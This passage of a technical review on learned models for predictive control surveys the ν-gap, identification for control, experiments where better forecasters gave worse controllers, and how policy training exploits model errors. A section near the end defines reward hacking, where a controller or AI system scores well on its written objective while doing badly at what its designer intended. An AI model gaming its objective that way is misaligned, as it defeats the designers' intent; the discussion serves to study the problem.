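The denominator makes $\kappa$ small for two large responses, even when they are far apart. The numbers 100 and −100 differ by 200, but $\kappa$ is only $200/10{,}001\approx0.02$. For 1 and −1 it is $2/2=1$, the largest possible value. This suits feedback control, where differences matter most when responses are neither very strong nor very weak. If a system responds very strongly, feedback holds the output near the target whatever the exact response is, and if it responds very weakly, feedback has little effect.

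JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.02 between $P_1$ and $P_3$, and 0.89 between $P_1$ and $P_2$. The first value matches the calculation above exactly, because the two systems' responses at zero frequency are 100 and −100. The second occurs at about ten cycles per second, where the response of $P_1$ has fallen to about 1.5 and the lags have changed both the size and the timing of $P_2$'s response. A more familiar measure, the largest plain difference over all frequencies, ranks the pairs in the wrong order, with 4.8 for $P_1$ and $P_2$ and infinity for $P_1$ and $P_3$.

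The metric comes with a guarantee. One can measure how far a controller $C$ keeps a model $P$ from instability by the smallest value over all frequencies of

$$\frac{|1+PC|}{\sqrt{1+|P|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C|^2}}.$$

If this margin is $m$, the controller also stabilises every system whose ν-gap from the model is less than $m$. For $P_1$ with $u=r-y$, the margin is about 0.71, so the guarantee covers $P_3$, whose ν-gap from $P_1$ is 0.02, but not $P_2$, whose ν-gap is 0.89. Papageorgiou and Lanzon (2006), in *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees*, extend this reasoning to other descriptions of model error and show that a smaller distance guarantees a larger remaining margin and a smaller difference in performance.

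A large ν-gap does not prove that a controller will fail. The controller with a gain of 0.2 stabilises both $P_1$ and $P_2$, although the guarantee does not cover it. The ν-gap is also hard to apply to DPC. It applies to linear systems, so an engineer would have to linearise the neural model and its policy around each operating point. It also requires the plant's response, which the engineer lacks, though a detailed simulator could stand in for the plant.

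### Identification for control

Control engineers call fitting models to data *system identification*. Until the late 1980s, they usually fitted the best model they could and then designed a controller as if the model were the true plant. Around 1990, researchers began to treat the two steps as one problem. This field, called *identification for control*, had produced an estimated 1,500 papers by 2003.

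Gevers' review explains their main conclusion with a formula. Let $G_0$ be the plant, $\hat G$ the model and $C$ the controller, all as frequency responses. The difference between how the output follows the target on the plant and how it does so in the model is

$$\frac{G_0C}{1+G_0C}-\frac{\hat GC}{1+\hat GC}=(G_0-\hat G)\cdot\frac{C}{(1+G_0C)(1+\hat GC)}.$$

In closed loop, the model error $G_0-\hat G$ is multiplied by a factor that depends on the controller. At low frequencies $G_0C$ and $\hat GC$ are usually large, which makes this factor small, so feedback corrects even large errors. The model has to be accurate mainly near the frequency where feedback starts to become less effective, typically around where the magnitude of $G_0C$ falls to 1. Ordinary fitting instead makes the model most accurate at the frequencies where the recorded inputs had most of their power.

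The best data therefore come from the plant running under the controller the engineer is about to design. A simulated experiment illustrates the benefit of feedback during recording. The plant was a linear system that a simple feedback controller destabilises at gains above 2.2. The task was to find, from 1,000 measurements, the highest gain that would be safe with 95% confidence. The answer averaged 1.36 over 100 repetitions when the data were recorded in open loop with random inputs. It averaged 2.04, and varied much less, when a mild controller was running and its target was changed at random.

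The two experiments produced equally large movements in the output. Feedback limited the output's movement in the second, so that experiment could use a test signal with 18 times the variance of the first. The feedback helped because the engineers were also changing the target strongly, so the result does not contradict the earlier warning about data recorded under feedback.

The controller that should be running during the recording is not yet known. Researchers therefore proposed repeating a cycle of fitting a model, designing a controller from it, and running that controller to record new data. Process industries quickly adopted this, partly because plant operators disliked switching off their controllers for experiments. Gevers reports that most of the improvement usually came from the first round of data recorded under feedback. But the rounds do not in general converge to the best achievable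 controller, and they may not even end with a stable one.

Later researchers replaced the single model with the set of all models consistent with the data, and looked for controllers that work acceptably for every model in the set. They also studied how little experimentation would be enough, since by a common estimate model development takes 75% of the cost of an advanced control project. The best experiment still depends on the unknown plant, so an engineer has to start with a rough model and use it to plan a better experiment.

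These results concern linear models and controllers derived from them by formula. In the gain-limit experiment, the fitted model also had the correct structure, so noise was the only source of error. DPC with a neural model satisfies neither condition, but the argument that the relevant errors depend on the controller does not rely on linearity.

### When an inaccurate model is good enough

The first room example can be turned around. Take the same recordings, with large temperature variations and tiny inputs, but a different model:

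$$x'=0.5x+1.1u.$$

A second model gets the heater's effect right but badly underestimates how well the room holds its temperature. Its forecasts explain only 75% of the variance, compared with 99.9% for the model that made the room unstable. The best gain for this second model is $0.5/1.1\approx0.45$, which halves the error at every step when applied to the plant.

Malikopoulos (2026), in *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, gives conditions under which a wrong model yields exactly the right inputs. In the recursion for the policy gradient, the model influences the computed effect of an input on the total cost only through the input sensitivity $B_t$ and the *costate* $\lambda_{t+1}$, which is the effect of the next state on that cost. Under his assumptions, which include a cost that is quadratic in the input, the model and the plant have the same optimal inputs if their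 input sensitivities, costates and states along the trajectory agree.

The last two conditions are demanding. Computing $\lambda$ involves the model's derivatives at all later steps. A model that passes through the same states as the plant at every moment can be wrong only off the optimal trajectory. Malikopoulos encourages this agreement by running the model alongside the plant and penalizing any difference between their states. This requires measurements from the plant, whereas DPC trains its policy without them.

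The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because when the input is limited, an inaccurate model can still give the right input. Suppose the best input minimises $|u|+cu$ for $u$ between −1 and 1. The best input is −1 for every $c$ above 1, so a model with $c=2$ gives the right input for a plant with $c=5$.

In *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) require the controller to stabilise the plant at close to the lowest possible cost, which is a weaker requirement than identical inputs. They assume that the model is exact at the target and that its error elsewhere is at most $c\,(|x|+|u|)$, so the error may grow in proportion to the size of the state and the input. If $c$ is small enough, controllers that solve the optimal-control problem exactly in the model, including MPC with a long enough horizon,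 meet this requirement.

Earlier thresholds of this kind became stricter as the horizon grew, because the proofs allowed errors to accumulate over the predicted steps. Moldenhauer and colleagues show that a stable loop damps old errors while new ones arise, as with $a=0.9$ above, so one threshold works for every horizon.

The threshold is still very strict. In their example, an upright pendulum, the model's only fault was a small numerical error in integrating the correct equations, and $c$ was about 1.5 millionths. The theory then guaranteed stability for all horizons of 45 steps or more. A learned model will rarely be that accurate, and in the room example with the weak heater, $c$ is 0.6. The proof also applies only where the error bound holds, which for a learned model means a region with enough data. A DPC policy would need a further allowance because it only approximates the optimal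 controller that the theorem describes.

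## What have experiments found about forecast accuracy and control?

Researchers compare forecasting with control by fitting several models of the same plant, measuring each model's forecast error on held-out data, and running a controller built from each model on the plant. In several of these experiments, the model with the lowest forecast error did not produce the best controller. Most of the controllers used online search, MPC or reinforcement learning, so the results are only indirect evidence about DPC.

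A comparison of controllers is fair only if they all run on the same plant. *CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models of a miniature racing car. With an MPC controller that adapts its model while driving, the average lap took 5.8 seconds with one model and 8.8 and 13.0 seconds with the others, counting each failed lap as 15 seconds. But each learned model also served as the simulated car, so the fastest laps may have come from the model that was easiest to drive rather than the one most like a real car.

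### Thousands of models of two simulated robots

*Objective mismatch* is the usual name for training a model for prediction accuracy when the goal is good control performance. The term comes from *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020). The experiments used PETS, which chooses each input by online search. It samples many input sequences, predicts the reward of each with the learned model, and draws new samples near the best ones. It uses the model's predictions but not its derivatives.

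Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart-pole, a cart that has to balance a pole, and 2,400 models of a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. They measured accuracy by *log-likelihood*, which is high when a model assigns high probability to the next states that occur. They then averaged the reward over ten runs with each model.

Models with a higher likelihood on trajectories from expert controllers tended to lead to higher reward, though with a lot of scatter. Likelihood on data spread across the whole state space had no clear relationship to reward. Such data include many states that a good controller never visits, and accuracy in those states has little effect on the reward.

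Training time also affected control. When the researchers trained cart-pole models on data from the whole state space, the reward peaked and then fell while the error on held-out data was still slowly improving. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error would not have given the best controller.

They also searched deliberately for a model that forecasts well but controls badly. They started with a cart-pole model that gave a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while penalizing any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. The inputs planned with the two models looked similar except for a peak about 25 steps into the run. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a model, but the result shows that models with similarly good likelihoods can differ greatly in control performance.

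To test the effect of data coverage, the researchers took models trained while the cart stayed near the centre of its track and used them to plan how to balance the pole elsewhere. Control worsened as the target moved away from the centre into regions with less data.

### Longer training in a simulated neural population

*History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (Pagadala, October 2026) reported a case in which ordinary training improved a model's forecasts but made control worse. The plant is a simulated group of 64 neurons that fire more often under brighter light. Every 50 milliseconds the controller sets the brightness so that the average firing rate follows targets between 12 and 40 Hz. A hidden *gain* $s$ scales the neurons' sensitivity to light, so the same light drives them 40% more strongly at $s=1.4$ than at $s=1$.

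A small neural network predicts the next firing rate from the last four rates, the last four brightness settings and a proposed new setting. It was trained on 100 simulated populations with gains between 0.6 and 1.4, under randomly changing light. At each step, the controller compares the predicted costs of 101 brightness settings and applies the one with the lowest. The cost includes the tracking error and penalties for bright light and abrupt changes. The controller uses no gradients, and because it looks only one step ahead, prediction errors cannot accumulate over a long rollout.

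Pagadala fixed the analysis before simulating the 50 new populations for the first test. Training the network for 10,000 passes through the data instead of 900 reduced its one-step error from 1.61–1.85 Hz to about 1.4 Hz. But the longer training worsened tracking at every gain from 0.6 upwards, increasing the tracking error by 0.58 Hz at a gain of 1.0 and by 1.86 Hz at 1.4.

Across 60 versions of the network saved during training, the correlation between forecast error and control error was 0.81 at a gain of 0.6 but −0.08 at a gain of 1.4. Forecast error therefore predicted control error well for weakly responding populations but did not predict it for strongly responding ones.

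Pagadala suspected that the problem was the network's input sensitivity, which barely changed with the gain. If the network underestimates the effect of light on a strongly responding population, the controller overreacts, as the room's controller did when its model made the heater too weak.

The second test, on 50 more populations, gave the network an estimate of the hidden gain as an extra input. The estimate was a single multiplier on the effect of light. A linear model ran alongside the network and updated the multiplier after every step, using the linear model's latest prediction error. At the four highest gains, from 1.0 to 1.4, increasing training from 900 to 6,000 passes worsened tracking by 1.09 Hz for the plain network but improved it by 1.07 Hz for the network with the gain estimate.

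The table lists average tracking errors in Hz from the second test. The network with the gain estimate trained for up to 6,000 passes. The conventional controller is a PI controller, which reacts to the current error and the sum of past errors and needs no learned model.

| Controller | Gain 0.6 | Gain 1.0 | Gain 1.4 | Average over nine gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 900 passes | 1.63 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 1.73 |
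| Network, 10,000 passes | 1.64 | 1.92 | 4.47 | 2.29 |
| Network with gain estimate | 1.57 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| Linear model, all coefficients updated | 1.61 | 0.99 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| Conventional controller | 1.67 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 1.45 |

The missing information seems to have mattered more than the network's flexibility. A linear model that kept adapting did as well as the best network, and a linear model that updated only the multiplier gained 87% as much as one that updated all ten coefficients. The well-tuned conventional controller also beat both plain networks on average.

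Pagadala also tested two other changes, which helped the plain network less than the gain estimate did. One was to stop training at the point that gave the best control on separate populations. The other was to include recordings made under the network's own control in the training data. At a gain of 1.4, early stopping reduced the 10,000-pass network's error by 2.45 Hz and the recordings reduced it by 2.21 Hz, compared with 3.21 Hz for the gain estimate.

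The explanation based on input sensitivity is incomplete. With the gain estimate, the network's sensitivity rose with the gain 84% as steeply as the adapting linear model's. The figure was 39% for the plain network after 10,000 passes and 9% after 900, yet the network with 900 passes controlled better than the one with 10,000. The average sensitivity may matter as well as its slope, because a model that overstates the effect of light makes the controller more cautious.

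The effects nearly vanished when Pagadala raised the random noise in the neurons fourfold. At high gains, the benefit of the gain estimate fell from 1.84 to 0.04 Hz. Longer training now helped slightly, with an average tracking error across all nine gains of 2.27 Hz instead of 2.30. The study also covers only one kind of simulated plant, and its hidden change is a single multiplier, which suits an estimator with one parameter.

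### Coverage and noise in a simulated tokamak

Shi, Ding and colleagues examined how training data affect forecasting and control in a tokamak in *From Forecasting to Feedback* (November 2026). An earlier trial on the EXL-50U fusion device motivated the work. A learned model had followed a recorded trajectory for 1,314 steps, and a controller had performed acceptably inside a learned model. But on the device, the plasma began to drift from its targets after the learned controller took over.

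The new experiment used a physics solver as the plant. The controller sets the voltages of magnetic coils every millisecond to keep the plasma's current and shape on target. The researchers collected four datasets by either fixing four physical parameters or varying them between trajectories, and either keeping the plasma-current target fixed or ramping it to a new value. For each dataset, they trained separate models on 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 trajectories, for a total of 16 models.

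Each increase in training data reduced the average error across all four kinds of trajectory only for the model trained with varied physics and varied targets. When both were fixed, going from 500 to 5,000 trajectories cut the error on similar trajectories from 0.345 to 0.135, but the average error on the other three kinds rose from 0.960 to 1.060.

The researchers then trained policies inside the four models trained on the most data. They used PPO, which learns from sampled rewards, so no gradients passed through the models. They tested each policy on the solver in six runs, one for each combination of three current targets and standard or altered physics. Each run lasted 400 steps unless control failed and the solver stopped it early.

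| Training data | Forecast error | Runs completed | Average length | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics, fixed target | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% |
| Varied physics, fixed target | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Fixed physics, varied target | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Varied physics, varied target | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

The forecast errors are averages over all four kinds of trajectory, scaled so that different quantities are comparable. The model with the highest forecast error also completed the fewest runs. But among the other three models, those with lower forecast errors had shorter runs on average.

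Forecast errors under similar conditions did not predict the failures either. The policy trained with the model that had the best overall forecasts failed after 173 steps in a run with standard physics and a target of 400 kiloamperes. That model's error was 0.172 on recorded trajectories with standard physics and a changing current. The model trained on varied physics and a fixed target had an error of 1.400 on those trajectories, yet its policy lasted 377 steps with the same physics and target as the first policy's run.

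The order of the last three models is weak evidence. Each of their policies failed exactly one run, so the differences in average length depend entirely on when that run ended. Shi and colleagues trained one policy per configuration and ran each test once, so another policy trained in the same model might have failed elsewhere or not at all. The two models with varied physics also received the physical parameters as inputs, while the other two did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of coverage from that of the extra inputs.

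The researchers trained a second set of policies with random noise added to the inputs, which engineers often do to try to make a policy robust. These policies completed 5 of 24 runs and lasted 208 steps on average. Their counterparts trained without noise completed 19 of the 24, including the same 5, and lasted 373 steps on average. In the 5 runs that both completed, the average error in plasma current was 25 kiloamperes for the policies trained with noise and 10 for those trained without it.

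The drop occurred for all four models, so bad luck with one policy is unlikely to explain it. But the experiment tried only one noise setting, so it does not show that noise during training is harmful in general. The researchers had also already added a different random variation to the inputs when they recorded the trajectories for all four models.

### The better forecaster on a real drone experiment

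Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation*, found a much larger mismatch on real equipment. A rope connects a drone to one end of a beam that pivots at the other end. The drone moves up and down to tilt the beam and roll a ball to a target position. The controller is a nonlinear MPC that plans half a second ahead, 60 times a second. Its solver uses the model's derivatives, as DPC does, but it trains no policy.

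The researchers compared three models. The first uses only the equations of motion. The second adds a structured correction, which adjusts the beam's slope at each position and includes friction that can only oppose the ball's motion. The third adds a small neural network that can correct the ball's acceleration more freely.

| Model | Position forecast error after one second | Error with fixed targets (cm) | Error with moving targets (cm) | Runs completed |
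|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations alone | Baseline | 3.64 | 2.51 | 54 of 54 |
| With structured correction | 20% lower | 1.80 | 1.58 | 54 of 54 |
| With neural network | 36% lower | 19.45 | 12.78 | 48 of 54 |

The neural network gave the best forecasts and by far the worst control. To investigate why, Liu and colleagues calculated how each model's predictions respond to a small change in the drone's commanded speed. In a linear approximation, the equations predict that raising the speed by 10 centimetres per second moves the ball 0.59 centimetres after half a second, or 0.53 with the structured correction. The neural network predicts a movement of 0.02 centimetres in the opposite direction. It predicts movement in the usual direction only beyond the controller's horizon, so the solver finds almost no benefit in commands that the other models predict will move the ball.

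The researchers recorded the training data with a feedback controller running, so the network may have mistaken part of the controller's reaction to the ball for an effect of the drone's speed. The study did not test this or measure how the real ball responds to small changes in the drone's speed.

Liu and colleagues tested three other explanations, one of which was that the solver worked poorly with the neural network. They took 156 control problems from the experiment and let the solver run for up to 2,000 updates, instead of the single update the real controller had made. It converged on 81 problems with the neural network and on 153 with the structured correction. They then tried better solver settings on the real device. With a fixed target, the average error did not improve. With a target that moved in a sine wave, the root-mean-square error fell from 16.5 centimetres to 9.8 with one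 setting and 11.3 with another, but three of the six runs ended early because the computation took too long. The structured model's error in the same task was under 2 centimetres.

Another possible explanation was that the neural network misjudged the beam angle needed to hold the ball still, but its errors there were not consistently larger than the structured model's. The last was that the training data did not cover enough of the states encountered. About 15 to 18% of the measured states were unusually far from the training data, compared with 1 to 3% in the held-out recordings. But some runs with large tracking errors stayed close to the training data throughout. Poor solver convergence and unfamiliar states may each have contributed, but neither explains all of the failure.

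### Better derivatives, worse forecasts

Two older simulated experiments give more direct evidence that derivatives matter. In *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition*, Jackson, Tracy and colleagues (2022) fitted models with and without a penalty on derivative errors. They did not know the plant's true derivatives, so they penalized differences from the derivatives of a simplified physical model. The controller was a linear MPC, which uses the model's derivatives to approximate it around a planned trajectory.

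A quadrotor had to return to a point from 50 starting states, many more extreme than those in training. It succeeded in 80% of tests with the derivative penalty, 18% without it, and 82% with the simplified physical model alone. The penalty therefore mainly kept the learned model from sharply reducing the success rate. In successful runs, however, the median tracking error was 0.11 with the penalty and 0.30 with the physical model alone.

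Their comparison of forecast and derivative errors comes from a different task, in which a small aeroplane slows sharply to perch. Over 100 test trajectories, the model trained with the derivative penalty had larger forecast errors but smaller derivative errors, and it tracked the planned path more closely. It also learned from 8 trajectories, while the other model learned from 24.

Better forecasts cannot explain this improvement, because the forecasts were worse. But the penalty also gave the model physical knowledge that the other model lacked, which could have helped in other ways. Jackson and colleagues warn that the penalty may do harm if the simplified model's derivatives have the wrong sign.

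### How useful is forecast error?

A large forecast error is a reasonable warning of poor control. In the tokamak study, the model with the worst forecasts completed the fewest runs, and on the drone, the structured correction improved both forecasts and control. Forecast error is much less reliable for choosing between models that all forecast fairly well, which is often the choice an engineer faces. It is more informative when the test data resemble the states and inputs that occur under the new controller, as the expert trajectories did for the cart-pole.

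Good control is sometimes possible even with a very poor forecast. In a numerical example from Malikopoulos, the plant and the model both start at a state of 1.5. Without input, the plant's state grows to about 9.1 in six seconds, while the model's shrinks to 0.04. His method still recovers the best input by using measurements from the plant.

These experiments do not show how often the model with the best forecasts gives worse control than another model in practice. Researchers are more likely to publish such a surprising result than a case in which the better forecaster also gave better control. Only Lambert's and Pagadala's experiments included enough models to estimate a correlation between forecast accuracy and control performance, and both used simulated plants.

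An engineer can reduce the risk by measuring more than forecast error. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) also measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on its inputs, and whether the model improves control in paired closed-loop runs. In the drone experiment, checking how the neural network responded to small changes in speed would have revealed its unusual behaviour before the first flight.

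### Have any experiments isolated the gradients?

None of the experiments above both trained a policy and used the model's derivatives, as DPC does. The table adds an experiment in a house that did both.

| Plant | Optimiser | Uses the model's derivatives | Trains a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole and half-cheetah | Online sampling search | No | No |
| Neural population | Search over 101 inputs | No | No |
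| Tokamak | PPO inside the model | No | Yes |
| Drone and ball | Nonlinear MPC | Yes | No |
| Quadrotor and aeroplane | Linear MPC | Yes | No |
| House | DPC | Yes | Yes |

The house is from the study by Xu and colleagues, who compared the usual two-stage training with training the model and the policy together. Joint training raised the median guaranteed lower bound on the probability of respecting the limits from 0 to 0.814. It also reduced the average allowance for first-step prediction error by 31%. Because joint training changed both the forecasts and the gradients, the result does not show which one raised the bound.

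*On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* measures gradient error directly, but only in a small artificial problem. It compares the policy gradients from deliberately wrong models with the true gradient. The sign matters most, because a gradient with the wrong sign makes the policy worse at every update. The paper then adds recorded prediction errors back to the model's forecasts, so that the predicted states match a real trajectory. This makes the gradient much more accurate, even though the formulas for the model's derivatives stay the same. Errors in the predicted states can therefore make a gradient inaccurate too, partly because the derivatives are evaluated at the wrong states.

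A differentiable simulator would allow a clearer test. An engineer could train one policy entirely through the simulator, and a second on the simulator's states but with a learned model's derivatives. Any consistent difference in control would come from the derivatives. Training a third policy entirely through the learned model would show how much harm the model's errors in predicting states add. *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models* combines real trajectories with a model's derivatives, but none of these experiments makes the full comparison for a learned model.

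## How does policy training exploit a model's errors?

A model's errors make it underestimate the cost of some policies and overestimate the cost of others. Training minimizes predicted cost, so it tends to pick a policy whose cost the model underestimates. In the earlier ventilation example, the trained policy preheated the house because the model underestimated the heat loss above 22 degrees. If the model had overestimated that loss, preheating would have looked wasteful, the trained policy would have avoided it, and nobody would have discovered the error.

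Policy training exploits a model's errors when the optimiser chooses a policy because those errors lower its predicted cost. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. A policy can also suffer from a model error without exploiting it. If a window seal breaks a year after training, the house costs more to heat than the model predicted, but that error played no part in the choice of policy. Longer training would not affect the broken seal, but it can make exploitation worse because the optimiser has more time to find errors to exploit.

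### Why the best-looking policy is overrated

Choosing the policy with the lowest predicted cost tends to produce an overoptimistic prediction, even if the model's errors are random. Suppose two policies would each cost 100 euros a month, and the model's prediction for each is independently equally likely to be 1 euro too high or 1 euro too low. The error averages zero for a policy chosen in advance. But if the engineer picks the policy with the lower prediction, that prediction is too low in three of the four cases, and by 50 cents on average across all four.

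The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 100 policies each have a true cost of 100 euros, and the errors in their predicted costs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 euros. The lowest predicted cost is then, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the true cost, so the engineer expects to pay about 90 euros but pays 100. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for this average error as $\sigma m_N$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $m_N$ is the expected largest value among $N$ standard normal numbers. $m_N$ is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

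The errors don't have to be normal or independent. Let $J(w)$ be the true cost of the policy with weights $w$ and $\hat J(w)$ its predicted cost. If the prediction is right on average for every fixed policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_w \hat J(w)\right]\le \min_w \mathbb{E}\left[\hat J(w)\right]=\min_w J(w).$$

The left side is the average cost the model predicts after optimisation, and the right side is the lowest cost any policy can actually achieve. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias for data-driven decisions in general. The bias is usually called the *optimizer's curse*, a term Smith and Winkler introduced in 2006.

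An overrated policy can still be a good choice. In the example with 100 equal policies, the engineer loses nothing by picking the best-looking one, and only the forecast of the bill is wrong. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments tested in experiments, treats the overestimate and the loss from choosing the wrong option as separate problems that need different corrections. If the true costs of the 100 policies also varied, with a standard deviation of 4 euros, the best-looking one would appear about 14 euros cheaper than average, and about half of that saving would be real.

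A learned model makes similar errors for similar policies, so the thousands of policies that DPC passes through during training count as far fewer independent candidates. But DPC updates the policy using the model's derivatives rather than at random, which can lead it towards the model's errors.

### How gradients lead towards errors

Call the model *optimistic* about a policy if it predicts a lower cost than the policy would have on the plant, and let $O(w)=J(w)-\hat J(w)$ measure by how much. Training moves the weights in the direction

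$$-\nabla\hat J(w)=-\nabla J(w)+\nabla O(w).$$

The first term on the right lowers the true cost, and the second increases the model's optimism. The first term is often much larger at the start of training, so the true cost falls. Near the best policy, $\nabla J$ approaches zero and the second term dominates.

For example, suppose a policy has one weight, $w$, and its true cost is $J(w)=2+(w-1)^2$. The engineer recorded the data with a policy at $w=0$. The model is accurate there, but elsewhere it underestimates the cost by $O(w)=w^2/2$, which grows with distance from $w=0$.

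| Weight $w$ | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Training from $w=0$ lowers the predicted cost all the way to $w=2$, where the policy is no better than at the start. Stopping at $w=1$ would have been best, but the predicted cost doesn't show this because it keeps falling past that point.

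Testing a policy on new scenarios does not reveal that it exploits a model's errors if the same model predicts the outcomes. This matters for DPC because training usually stops when the cost on separate validation scenarios stops falling. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) tried a similar check on new starting states and found it insufficient because the model "tends to make consistent mistakes". The check can detect a policy that works only on its training scenarios, but not one that relies on an error the model also makes in the validation scenarios.

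### The comparison with adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. The attacker computes how the network's output depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that favors misclassification. If the output depends equally on 10,000 pixels, the shifts together have 10,000 times the effect of one. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel, typically producing about 100 times the effect of one.

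DPC adjusts thousands of policy weights together, using the model's derivatives. As Kurutach and colleagues also note, these derivatives were not trained to match the plant's. Small errors in many of them can therefore add up to a large error in the predicted cost.

The analogy with adversarial images has limits. A policy can only reach states that the model produces in response to permitted inputs, whereas an attacker can change any pixel. Training exploits an error only if doing so lowers the predicted cost, which DPC averages over many scenarios, while an attacker is looking for a wrong answer. Exploitation also often takes the policy far from the training data, although an adversarial image usually looks almost the same as the original. After deployment, the controller measures the plant at every step, so it may correct part of the damage.

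Any method that compares predicted costs can exploit an error that makes the predicted cost too low, including methods that don't use gradients, such as random search and evolution. Gradients make the search more efficient, though gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches the error.

### A definition based on rankings

Most formal work describes exploitation as overestimated performance. According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), this work bounds how far a policy's performance on the plant can fall below the model's prediction. The bound depends on how much the model's dynamics differ from the plant's.

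*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by Bhamidipaty and co-workers at Edinburgh and Stanford, instead defines exploitation by how the model ranks policies. Let $J_P$ be a policy's cost on the plant and $J_M$ its cost in the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_M(\pi)<J_M(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_P(\pi)>J_P(\pi').$$

In other words, the model ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$, but $\pi'$ is better on the plant. (The paper uses rewards, which only changes the direction of the inequalities.) A model that underestimates every policy's cost by exactly 20 euros is not exploitable under this definition, because it still ranks the policies correctly. A model whose predictions are all within one cent may still be exploitable, because errors that small can reverse the order of two policies with nearly equal costs.

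The definition is related to the gradients of the policy's cost in the model and on the plant. Suppose a small change to a policy lowers its cost in the model but raises it on the plant. The model and the plant then give opposite rankings to the policy with that change and the policy with the opposite change. If neither gradient is zero, such a change exists unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

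Even a slight disagreement between the model's gradient and the plant's is enough to produce a reversed pair, meaning two policies whose costs are in opposite order in the model and on the plant. Suppose a policy has two weights, and the gradient of the cost is $(1,0)$ on the plant and $(1,0.1)$ in the model, so the two gradients are less than 6 degrees apart. A small step in the direction $(1,-20)$ raises the plant's cost and lowers the model's, because the cost changes at a rate of $1$ on the plant and $1-2=-1$ in the model.

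### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

The paper's main theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and inputs, and policies that may choose their inputs at random. It applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy and every policy sufficiently similar to it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the plant does, or all the policies have the same cost in the model, or all have the same cost on the plant.

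If the two gradients point in different directions anywhere in the set, a reversed pair exists by the argument above. Otherwise, they point in the same direction throughout the set. In a finite task, a policy's cost is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so the cost's values on a small set determine its values everywhere. The proof uses this to show that gradients that point in the same direction throughout a small set force the same ranking of all policies.

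The theorem also applies to the set of policies within any chosen margin of the best one, so reversed pairs occur even among policies that a sensible training method might choose. Restricting the comparison to a short list of policies can avoid exploitation in some tasks, but the paper found no general conditions that guarantee this.

But the theorem only shows that a reversed pair exists, not that training will choose the worse policy in the pair or that the difference in cost is large. In the example with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, a small training step along the negative of the model's gradient also lowers the plant's cost. A small gradient step makes the policy worse on the plant only if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. The theorem also does not apply directly to most uses of DPC, where temperatures, currents and inputs vary continuously.

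### The link to reward hacking

*Reward hacking* happens when a controller or AI system scores well on its written objective but does badly at what its designer wanted. The error is in the objective rather than the model. The float's training penalty is a mild example, because it put the best-scoring position slightly above the limit even in a perfect model.

In 2022, Skalse and co-workers defined reward hacking as a pair of policies that two reward functions rank in opposite orders. The definition of model exploitation adapts theirs by replacing the two reward functions with two models. The new theorem covers both reward hacking and model exploitation, and includes their main result as a special case.

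Every case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking. Suppose the model wrongly ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$. We can reproduce this mistake under the plant's true dynamics with a new objective that rewards each state-input pair according to how much more often $\pi$ visits it on the plant than $\pi'$ does. This objective also ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$.

A model error cannot always reproduce the effect of an error in the cost function. Suppose an engineer compares two fixed schedules for heating a house, one using gas and the other electricity, only by their energy costs. A wrong energy price can reverse the ranking, but an error in the temperature model cannot, because each schedule uses a fixed amount of energy whatever the temperature.

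The two problems also look different after deployment. If the objective is wrong, the policy may achieve the low cost predicted during training and still not behave as the engineer wanted, and a more accurate model will not help.

### How long a horizon is safe?

Tiny reversals are almost unavoidable and often harmless, so the paper also defines a weaker condition. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it reverses the order of two policies whose costs differ by more than $\varepsilon$ both in the model and on the plant.

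A standard result called the *simulation lemma* limits how large such reversals can be. Let each step's cost lie between 0 and 1, and give a cost $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The *effective horizon* is $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the largest possible total cost. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and inputs. In its original form, from Kearns and Singh (2002), the lemma then gives, for every policy,

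$$|J_P(\pi)-J_M(\pi)|\le \delta h(h-1).$$

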